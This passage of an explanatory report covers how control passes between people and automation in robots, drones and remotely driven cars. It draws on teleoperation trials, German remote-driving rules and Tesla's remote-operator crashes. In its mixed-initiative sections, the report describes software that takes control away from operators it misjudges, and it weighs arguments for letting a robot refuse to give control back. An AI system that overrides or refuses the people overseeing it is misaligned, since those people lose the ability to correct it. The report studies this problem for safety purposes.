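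Davidsastresas tested the update with four copies of QGroundControl and simulated drones. This is a good way to check whether the programs are consistent about who is in control, but checking whether four people would agree requires asking them during a handover, preferably just after a link has dropped. The documents for Spot, JAUS and Franka likewise specify what the software should do, not how often operators misread it. So the best evidence that a token isn't enough still comes from accidents such as the McCain's, not from experiments with robot operators.

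A poor link makes it harder for operators to check for themselves. In *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks*, Mainprice, Phillips-Grafflin and colleagues describe a team that operated a humanoid robot in the 2013 trials of a US disaster-response competition. The team designed its system for delays of up to five seconds, and the system requested a camera image only once every two seconds. The operators previewed each movement on screen and confirmed it before sending it to the robot.

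That confirmation covered the robot's next action, not who was in charge. An operator who had just taken over such a robot could test their control by moving a hand slightly, but might wait several seconds to see the result on camera. In that time they could easily decide that the command had failed and send it again. A short message from the robot naming the current holder would need far less data than a picture and would directly confirm who was in control.

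### Taking over from a learned policy

Some robots run on a learned policy, software trained on examples to turn camera images and other sensor readings into movements. A lease system can treat such a policy like any other program. If a person takes Spot's lease from the policy, the robot rejects any further commands from it.

In MAVLink, by contrast, a computer aboard the drone shares the drone's identity, so the drone trusts the computer's commands no matter who holds control from the ground. Ben's screen may correctly show that he has taken control from Ana while software aboard the drone is still steering it. The developer peterbarker asked how an operator could stop a "crazy" onboard computer. Another developer replied that such a computer isn't an operator, and that treating it as one would make the problem unsolvable.

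A person can take over a Franka arm by hand during an automatic task, but only after a safety rule has brought the arm to a monitored standstill. The person then presses two buttons on the arm's grip and moves the arm, while the interface shows "Assist" mode. Letting go of either button ends the takeover. If the reason for the standstill is also gone, the arm resumes its task and moves to its next position.

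A person therefore hands back control by letting go, without having to confirm it, though they may let go only because the arm is where they want it. Franka Robotics warns that if the standstill depends on a monitored area, the arm moves immediately when somebody releases a button outside that area. It recommends triggering the standstill with a separate safety input instead. Restarting takes an extra step when an outside program controls the arm through Franka's research interface, which is probably how most learned policies would run. The standstill then produces an error, and the program has to issue a new command before the arm moves again.

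Bystanders may get little warning. The lights on the arm's base can flash green during a countdown before a task starts, but the default countdown is zero seconds. The flashing shows that the arm is about to move but doesn't identify who started the task.

In *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) propose that people working with future robots wear headsets that overlay graphics on the room. The graphics would show who may currently command the robot, what their authority covers, which approvals are pending and how to override it. In one example, a robot helping a nurse lift a patient's leg must distinguish the nurse's commands from a remark by the patient or an explanation to a trainee. An experienced nurse could let a trainee control one step and keep the right to interrupt. A patient without a headset would see none of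 the graphics, but a light or a spoken announcement from the robot would reach everyone in the room.

The same applies to a humanoid in a home if a remote worker can take it over when its policy gets stuck. The worker might take over with a pedal or a headset, which the household wouldn't see. The owner's consent could be a step in the transfer, as Ana's is in MAVLink's scheme, and pressing a button on the robot, like Franka's, would show that someone at home had agreed at that moment.

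A token for commands wouldn't cover everything the household cares about, though. Boston Dynamics requires a lease to move Spot but not to view its camera images. If a home robot worked the same way, taking the token back from the remote worker would stop them from moving the robot but not from watching. The household would need separate signals for who is moving the robot and who is looking through its cameras.

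## What happens when the operator and the robot's software both claim control?

If the operator and the software can each switch control without the other's agreement, they may keep taking it back from each other. In trials with remotely driven robots, this happened when the operator was doing something sensible that the software classed as poor driving. The operator may know exactly who is driving and still dispute who should be. A control token doesn't settle this, because it stops them from commanding the robot at the same time but not from repeatedly taking control from each other.

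This dispute can arise only under mixed-initiative control, which Jiang and Arkin (2015) define as a strategy in which humans and robots "opportunistically seize (relinquish) initiative from (to) each other" during a mission. In the systems described here, the operator and a program can each switch the robot between teleoperation and autonomy, in which it drives itself to a chosen point, whereas under human-initiative control only the operator can switch. Engineers let the program switch modes because an operator who is busy, exhausted or cut off by a lost link may not switch when they should.

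### A rule for detecting poor driving

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a program that compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal planner would choose. The planner has a map but no knowledge of unexpected obstacles. The difference between the two speeds is the error. To keep brief dips from counting, the program smooths it:

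new smoothed error = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

A smoothed error of about 0.07 metres per second counts as large. The researchers chose both numbers so that the program would switch at roughly the moments when operators in an earlier experiment had switched for themselves. The error can't exceed 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot that has been driving perfectly suddenly stops, the smoothed error takes 20 updates to pass 0.07.

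The first version switched whenever the error crossed this line, and in a pilot test it switched far too often. The second used fuzzy logic, which replaces the line with overlapping categories of small, medium and large error. In effect, it switched when the error was large, unless the robot was reversing, because a reversing robot is probably getting out of a tight spot.

Under the rule, the robot switches to autonomy if the operator is driving badly, and the operator gets control if autonomy is doing badly. The switch happens without anyone having to accept it. Chiou and colleagues assumed that the operator would always be willing to take or give up control when the program switched. If the operator is writing notes when the program gives them control, nobody is driving the robot, although a slow ground robot will usually stand still.

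### How the overriding starts

In a simulator, the 16 participants performed better and reported a lower workload when the program could also switch than when only they could. On average, the program made 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run.

The next test used a real robot in a university building. Twelve volunteers drove it from another room, looking for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. Some drove up to a sign to read it, but the planner's route led to the middle of the room, so the detour registered as a large error. The program then switched to autonomy, and the operator, who hadn't finished, switched back. The program had to wait a couple of seconds after each switch before switching again, but that wasn't long enough to prevent further conflicts.

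Chiou and colleagues call this a "conflict for control". They inferred the conflicts from the operators' comments and the number of switches, rather than counting them directly. Operators switched 9.1 times per run when only they could switch. Under mixed initiative, where the program could also switch, there were 15.1 switches per run, 3.4 of them by the program. The operators therefore made 11.7 switches, 2.6 more than when they had sole power to switch, which fits the idea that they were taking control back.

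The advantage the program had shown in the simulator also disappeared. Runs took 350 seconds on average under mixed initiative and 328 when only the operator could switch, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Runs took longer when the program switched more often, which could be because the conflicts slowed people down or because struggling operators triggered more switches.

Better announcements probably wouldn't have ended these conflicts. In a later simulator test, the same controller sounded the alarm that aircraft use when an autopilot disconnects, and a synthetic voice named the new mode, but operators still had almost nine conflicts per run.

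### Fewer conflicts without an exchange

One remedy is to give the program better information about what the operator is doing. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) compared Chiou and colleagues' controller with a new one that also infers the operator's attention and intent, and applies seven rules to decide when to switch. Thirteen people drove a simulated robot with each controller.

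| Average per run | Earlier controller | Controller that infers attention and intent |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts for control | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |

Over 13 runs, these averages total 129 conflicts against 62, and 16 collisions against 3. The paper reports the difference in collisions as significant but prints p = 0.23, which is not significant. Its test statistic, Z = −2.266, corresponds to a p of about 0.023, so the printed figure is probably missing a zero. An experimenter counted the conflicts, which leaves some room for judgement, but collisions are harder to miscount.

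The new controller achieved this improvement through inference alone. It didn't ask the operator for control or wait for an answer, so the trial provides no evidence that an explicit exchange helps. If anything, it suggests that when the operator and the software disagree, avoiding unwanted transfers may be more useful than confirming transfers.

### What if the other side has to agree?

*Addressing agent disagreement in mixed-initiative traded control for confined-space manufacturing* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2017) describes an explicit exchange in which control changes hands only if the other side consents. Time limits keep the two from waiting for each other forever, and if they still disagree, priorities fixed in advance for the task determine who gets control. This resembles the pilots' exchange with a tie-breaker added, but someone has to choose the tie-breaker before knowing what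 the dispute will be about.

In *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues (2022) have the operator and the software negotiate instead. Rothfuß's doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (2022), sets out the rules. Either side can propose a switch, and each then indicates its preferred mode. The operator does this with two buttons, and a bar on the screen shows how much of the four-second limit remains. Either side can concede at any time.

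The program scores each mode from 0 to 1. The current mode gets 1 minus the error, which here also runs from 0 to 1, and the other mode always gets 0.8. The program backs the mode with the higher score, but it accepts a larger loss in score as time passes. If the acceptable loss grows at a steady rate (an illustrative choice), the number of seconds before the program gives way is four times the difference between the scores.

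| Situation | Score of current mode | Score of other mode | Program gives way after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator is on a detour (error 0.8) and wants to keep driving | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 s |
| Autonomy is driving perfectly (error 0) and the operator wants control | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 s |
| Autonomy is struggling (error 0.6) and the operator wants control | 0.4 | 0.8 | No wait, since it backs the same mode |

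The scores can never differ by more than 0.8, so the program always gives up control before the four seconds are up. An operator who keeps claiming control will therefore always get it, though they may have to wait a few seconds.

Ten experienced robot operators drove a simulated search-and-rescue mission with the negotiation scheme and with the original controller. They had 8 collisions in total with negotiation and 18 without it. Seven operators collided less often with negotiation, and none collided more often. Rothfuß reports no significance tests, but a simple sign test on those results gives a p of about 0.016. Average workload scores fell from 51.7 to 38.8 with negotiation, and eight of the ten operators found the original controller more intrusive.

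Of the 18 collisions with the original controller, 12 happened during conflicts, when the operators were too busy fighting for control to concentrate on obstacles. Only one of the 8 collisions with the negotiating controller happened during a negotiation. Disagreements were still common, with 7.1 successful negotiations per run compared with 8.7 conflicts with the original controller, so negotiation seems mainly to have made them safer. Inferring the operator's intent did make disagreements rarer, and a controller could combine the two methods, as some of the operators asked. One wanted the robot to recognize when they were looking for the mission's targets, so that they wouldn't have to negotiate the mode each time.

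The trial doesn't show that consent itself prevented collisions, because the scheme also gave operators a warning and a few seconds to react. A program that only announced each switch four seconds ahead might have prevented some of the same collisions. One operator also pointed out that somebody concentrating on the task might miss an offer, and another suggested a beep that continues until the operator has chosen.

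### Taking over a robot arm's task

An explicit request can be a nuisance, particularly when the robot is within reach. For a master's thesis in Vienna, *Evaluating the Impact of Human-to-Robot Communication Channels on Human-Robot Task Takeovers*, Brenter (2025) asked 20 people to build small Lego models with a robot arm. The person collected four bricks while the arm fetched the fifth. Sometimes a cue partway through meant that the person had to change colour, interrupt the arm and fetch the last brick themselves. Participants tried three ways of interrupting it, then rated how fluently they and the robot had worked together.

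| How the person interrupted the robot | Fluency, out of 10 | Chose it as favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a button on a screen | 6.6 | 0 |
| Touched the arm, which sensed the force | 6.9 | 2 |
| Reached for the brick, which a camera detected | 8.0 | 18 |

Reaching scored significantly higher than the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The method didn't affect how much people trusted the robot.

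However, the result is poor evidence against a well-designed button, because the button tested was made harder to press. In pilot sessions, people could interrupt the arm by pressing the space bar, and they found this so easy that they waited for the arm to move and then pressed it. Brenter replaced the space bar with an on-screen button and made the mouse pointer jump away from it at random.

Reaching for a brick overrides the robot, just as turning the wheel overrides an automated car, and in both cases a sensor may detect an override that nobody intended. During the pilot sessions, the arm sometimes blocked the camera's view of a person's hand, and the software misidentified part of the robot as the person's arm and stopped the task. Brenter moved the camera to reduce these errors. False alarms did little harm here because the robot could resume. The study had no disputes over control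 because the arm always yielded, and the ratings don't show whether anyone was mistaken about whose job the fifth brick was.

Other recent trials give mixed support to natural signals. In *When the Inference Meets the Explicitness* (Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, 2026), 75 people carried an aluminium bar past obstacles with a robot. They preferred directing the robot by voice to pressing buttons on the handle, even though the speech recognition made mistakes about 5% of the time and could lag by up to a second. They liked it best when the robot both predicted their route and accepted commands. But the person and the robot both held the bar throughout, so neither handed control to the other.

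In *Impact of different interfaces on trust during authority shifting* (2026), 13 people used a gesture to take over from a robot arm and then steered it with either a keyboard or a wrist tracker. They trusted the keyboard 0.36 points more on a five-point scale. The gesture was the same in both cases, so the difference relates to how they steered the arm rather than how they took control. The result suggests that people don't always trust the most natural-looking interface more.

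### Should a robot be able to refuse?

Chiou and colleagues suggest that an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre might refuse to hand over control, and that the software might require a handover in a critical situation. If both rules applied at once, the robot would again need a tie-breaker.

A robot's refusal to take control is usually easier to justify than its refusal to give it up. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997), in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, point out that a robot lacks information about what a person changed, or which parts of the task they finished, while in control. A robot that resumes with outdated information can do damage, so it makes sense for it to decline until it has checked. The person then has to notice the refusal before giving up control.

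The software could also prevent accidents by refusing to give up control. The operator may have knocked the joystick by accident or be looking at a camera image that is several seconds old. A robot arm may be holding a heavy part halfway to its destination. UN rules for automated cars allow a limited form of this refusal, in which a car may delay a driver's takeover during an emergency manoeuvre.

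The objection to letting the software refuse a takeover is that a person must always be able to take control, because the software may be wrong, and the error that makes a takeover necessary may also cause the refusal. The Birmingham program classed a deliberate detour as bad driving. If it could have refused to give control back, some operators might never have got close enough to read the signs. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a review covering both software agents and robots, makes the related point that greater autonomy shouldn't replace respect for the limits a user has chosen.

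Chiou and colleagues' simulator test provides some evidence on the other side, since people also did better when only the program could switch than when only they could. But they were driving a simple course that suited the program, so the result doesn't show what they would need if the program failed.

Much of the disagreement goes away if stopping the robot is treated separately from driving it. Anyone can already stop Franka's arm without holding the token. If the operator of a slow ground robot can always stop it at once, a short wait before they can drive it does little harm. The robot in the Birmingham building has a top speed of 0.4 metres per second, so it would travel at most 1.6 metres during four seconds of negotiation. A car at 130 km/h would travel 144 metres in that time. A drone can't simply stop wherever it is, so its operator needs a quick way to overrule the software's refusal,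 such as a second, deliberate press.

The operator and the software also don't need equal rights to control. At least four of Rothfuß's ten operators wanted more immediate influence over the outcome, and one proposed letting the operator take control without waiting, while the robot would still have to wait. This would probably keep most of the benefit of negotiating, because the typical conflict in these trials began when the software took control from an operator who was still using it.

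## How do remote operators take over road vehicles?

Many remote operators never take over. They give advice when a car needs it, but the car keeps driving itself. Tesla's remote staff, however, do sometimes steer. Germany has had an ordinance on remote driving since December 2025. It requires thorough checks that a remote driver is ready, but does less to make sure that everyone involved agrees on who is driving.

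### Advising a car that keeps driving

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies whether their remote staff ever drive the vehicles. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, replied that its specialists can only offer information or advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). A truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers its request for help, it is supposed to protect itself, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

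The robotaxi company Motional describes the process in more detail, in a letter published with Interiano's:

1. The car recognises a situation it is unsure about, stops safely and asks for help.
2. It sends the remote agent information about the situation and a proposed plan.
3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area.
4. The car checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it is safe.

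This exchange is about a plan, and the car has control throughout, so a lost message doesn't leave it without a driver. The car waits for an answer, which may hold up the traffic behind it. If the connection fails completely, Motional's car brings itself to a controlled stop.

The remote agent and the car's designers could still misunderstand who is checking the plan. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, lets its agents approve choices that take a car outside its pre-approved behaviour, but the car must still validate them. An agent might approve a plan too quickly, expecting the car to catch any problem, while the designers may have relied on the agent's judgement for that kind of problem.

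Advising also takes far fewer people than driving. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, which is about 43 cars per agent. A remote driver can't cover that many cars, and German law forbids remote drivers to drive more than one vehicle at a time.

The line between advising and driving isn't always sharp. Waymo told Markey that it hasn't used remote driving, but the same letter, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), describes a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a traffic lane. Deciding when a car moves and at which angle is closer to driving than to advising, though Waymo says nobody has ever used the tool outside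 training.

### Three possible drivers

When a car can be driven remotely, the automation, a remote driver or a person in the car may have control. This allows six transfers of control, compared with two between a pair of pilots.

Having a third possible driver also makes mistakes harder to spot. In a simple training aircraft, a pilot who knows they aren't flying also knows who should be, but a safety driver in a remotely driven car can correctly believe that they aren't driving and still be wrong about who is. Suppose the automation hands over to a remote driver and the safety driver misses the change. If the remote driver then asks the safety driver to take the wheel and the message gets lost, the safety driver won't notice that it's missing, because they still think the automation is driving. A display that only showed "automation off" wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't show which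 of the two people had control, so the confirmation should name the new driver.

Someone other than the giver or receiver of control may ask for the takeover. In two Tesla crashes in Austin, Texas, a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and a remote operator then took over from the automation.

A police officer may occasionally be a fourth candidate for control. In April 2026, the UK proposed guidance on how cars covered by the new UN rules on automated driving should respond to police officers and others directing traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer could rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive. An officer who gets into the car to drive would need to know that the remote operator had given up control.

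### How a remote drive starts in Germany

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) is the German transport ministry's ordinance on remotely driven vehicles. It runs until the end of November 2030 and limits remote driving to 80 km/h in approved areas. Its requirements can be arranged as a sequence:

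1. The vehicle tests its driving systems while stationary. The data connections, control station and data recorder must also be working.
2. The remote driver logs in with a personal key.
3. The control station checks that the driver is in position and attentive. The driver must also have passed a breath test for alcohol before starting work.
4. The driver confirms that they are ready.
5. The driver takes over. A light and a sound tell anyone in the vehicle that remote driving has begun, and an indicator stays on for as long as it lasts.
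6. When remote driving ends as planned, the occupants hear another sound. If it has ended for good, they must have a lasting indication of that too.

The ordinance doesn't prescribe how anyone requests the takeover or require the previous driver to offer control. Its steps are the same whether the vehicle was parked or driving itself beforehand. It doesn't change Germany's separate laws on automated driving.

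The fourth step resembles the pilots' acceptance, but it comes before the transfer, so "I am ready" doesn't show that the transfer has worked. The signals in the fifth step do indicate the transfer, but they are for the occupants. A control station would presumably show the remote driver that the vehicle was responding to their commands, though the ordinance doesn't list such a signal among its requirements for starting.

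The remote driver can check that they have control by touching the brake or turning the wheel slightly. The result should be visible almost at once, because Germany normally limits the delay to a fifth of a second.

### Letting go, on purpose or by accident

Remote driving can also end without a planned handover. The German ordinance then usually requires a minimal risk manoeuvre, like the one a Level 3 car performs when its driver doesn't respond. The table shows the requirement for each case.

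| Event | What the vehicle does | What the remote driver is told |
|---|---|---|
| The connection fails | Minimal risk manoeuvre | That the vehicle has stopped, if the connection allows |
| An occupant or the remote driver presses an emergency stop | Minimal risk manoeuvre | That the vehicle has stopped |
| The remote driver leaves their place | Minimal risk manoeuvre | That the vehicle has stopped |
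| The remote driver seems inattentive | Minimal risk manoeuvre if they ignore a warning | The warning, then that the vehicle has stopped |
| A safety driver uses the wheel or pedals | Switches off remote control | No specific signal required |

After a minimal risk manoeuvre, a person in the vehicle may drive it away, but remote driving may resume only when somebody has identified and fixed the cause. A remote driver whose video returns after the vehicle has stopped therefore can't just carry on. Some robots use expiring permissions for a similar purpose.

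Ordinary passengers can stop the vehicle but not drive it. If the vehicle carries passengers and nobody on board is meant to take over, the wheel and pedals must not affect remote driving. The passengers' emergency stop must be protected against accidental use. This division seems right because a frightened passenger who grabbed the wheel could do more harm than one who stopped the car.

The override for a safety driver is less well protected against accidental use. The ordinance requires remote control to switch off when the safety driver uses the wheel or pedals, but it sets no minimum force or duration. UN Regulation No. 157 does require such a threshold before a turn of the wheel ends automated lane keeping. Without one, a knee bumping the wheel could switch off remote control while the safety driver still thought the remote driver was steering.

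That would leave a gap in control, and the vehicle might not stop by itself. The ordinance requires the vehicle to detect a failed connection, a failed system or the edge of its approved area, but a touch on the wheel that looks deliberate is none of these. A manufacturer could add a threshold and a loud signal to both drivers. Without the signal, the remote driver might mistake a disconnected wheel for a fault, as the helmsman of the USS John S. McCain did.

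The ordinance is clearer about legal responsibility. It counts a remote driver as the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are required to. A remote driver who takes their hands off the wheel to answer a phone is therefore still the driver. It's less obvious how this applies in the seconds after a connection fails, when the remote driver may be unable to steer.

People outside the vehicle get the least information. A sign on the side window must identify the vehicle as remotely driven and give an emergency telephone number. But the sign is permanent, so a police officer or paramedic can't tell from it whether anyone is driving remotely at that moment.

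### What if the picture is late?

A remote driver can know that they have control and still steer badly because they are looking at the past. The German limit of 0.2 seconds covers two delays together, from the camera to the driver's screen and from the driver's controls to the vehicle's steering or brakes. If the total is longer, the control station must alert the driver, who has to slow down safely to a lower speed:

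new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ delay in seconds

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, 80 km/h becomes 64 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle travels 4.4 metres during the delay, the same distance as at 80 km/h with a normal connection. If the delay persists, the station repeats the calculation from the new speed, giving 51 km/h, then 41 km/h, and so on until the vehicle has almost stopped.

American companies set their own, varying limits on delay, according to Axios. Nuro reports a total delay of a few hundred milliseconds for its remote assistance. That's probably fine for advising a car that is driving itself, but a remote driver in Germany would have to slow down with that much delay.

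### Tesla's crashes after a remote takeover

Tesla published the narratives of its first 17 robotaxi crashes in May 2026, after withholding them for a year. In two of them, the car crashed after a remote operator took over. A report on a third such crash followed in July. The details in the table come from Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* and its later article on the Houston crash.

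| Crash | Before the takeover | What the car hit | Cause mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | The car wouldn't move forward and the safety monitor asked for help | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb, at 8 mph | None |
| Austin, January 2026 | The car had stopped and the safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade, at 9 mph | None |
| Houston, May 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out | A tree stump, at 2 mph | The stump was "hidden" |

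The July crash caused a minor injury, and the other two only damaged property.

None of these accounts mentions confusion about who had control, but they are only a few sentences long and don't rule it out. The word "hidden" suggests that the Houston operator couldn't see the stump, but the account doesn't establish whether the camera view was poor or whether somebody in the driver's seat would have missed it too.

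The accounts don't mention delay. At 8 mph, a car covers only about 70 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, so a delay of that size would probably explain little by itself. A delay of a second or more could explain more, but Tesla's delays in these crashes aren't public.

In the July crash, the operator "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned left before the car mounted the kerb, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both Austin crashes. If so, the monitors might have been able to override the remote operator. Investigators would need to know whether either monitor tried, or knew that the operator was now driving.

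Both Austin cars had stopped before the takeover, so there was time for a complete exchange of control. But if the operator and the monitor both understood that the operator was driving, and the software had already given the operator control, another spoken confirmation wouldn't have kept the car off the kerb, though better cameras or automatic braking might have. The German ordinance requires an emergency braking system, a forward view at least 210 degrees wide for cars, and a display of the vehicle's path. These measures are meant to help remote drivers drive well once they have control.

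The number of such crashes has since grown. Motorhead (2026), in the November newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five in which a Tesla remote operator was driving. In four, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took over. The narrative of the fifth gives no reason for the takeover. By the same count, none of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash.

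As with the pilots' accidents, these numbers can't give a crash rate, because Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators take over.

### Who does the crash record say was driving?

The official data are unclear about who was driving. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although the narratives describe a remote operator driving. In two of the reports, Tesla didn't mark a remote operator in the driver-type field. These probably covered the two Austin crashes, since Electrek describes the Houston report as the first in which Tesla filled in that field for a remote operator.

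Part of the explanation may be that US reporting rules cover crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. A car at 8 mph travels about 107 metres in that time, so a remote operator could take over, drive some distance and crash within the window. "Engaged" may therefore mean that the automation had been on recently, though this wouldn't justify leaving out the remote operator.

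*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. The analysis sorts crashes by whether a safety driver was present and whether the automation was on at impact, but it has no category for remote drivers. That gap matters more as safety drivers become less common. Among crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, the share with no safety driver rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025.

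IIHS, a road safety institute funded by US insurers, has asked NHTSA to record the level of automation immediately before impact and to distinguish remote operation from remote assistance. With both changes, researchers could find the crashes in which a remote driver had control, but they would still need the timing of each message and command to tell whether anyone was confused.

Rules for remote assistance are also still developing. Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote staff, and his office argues that cars without a safety driver need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group responsible for the new automated driving rules lists remote assistance among the topics that the first versions don't address.

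### A chance to test the handover

The companies' letters and Tesla's crash reports don't compare different ways of confirming a remote takeover, so they can't show which works best. Germany may produce better evidence, because its ordinance requires anyone who obtains a permit for a remotely driven vehicle to arrange a scientifically independent study. The study must examine the vehicle's effects on traffic safety and on the remote driver, and whether the ordinance's requirements are suitable. Interim reports are due every year, and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration.

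The ordinance doesn't require these studies to measure confusion about who has control, but researchers could adapt the test suggested earlier for pilots and run it with a remote driver and a safety driver on a closed track. The test would be especially useful after the safety driver had unintentionally switched off remote control with a light touch on the wheel.
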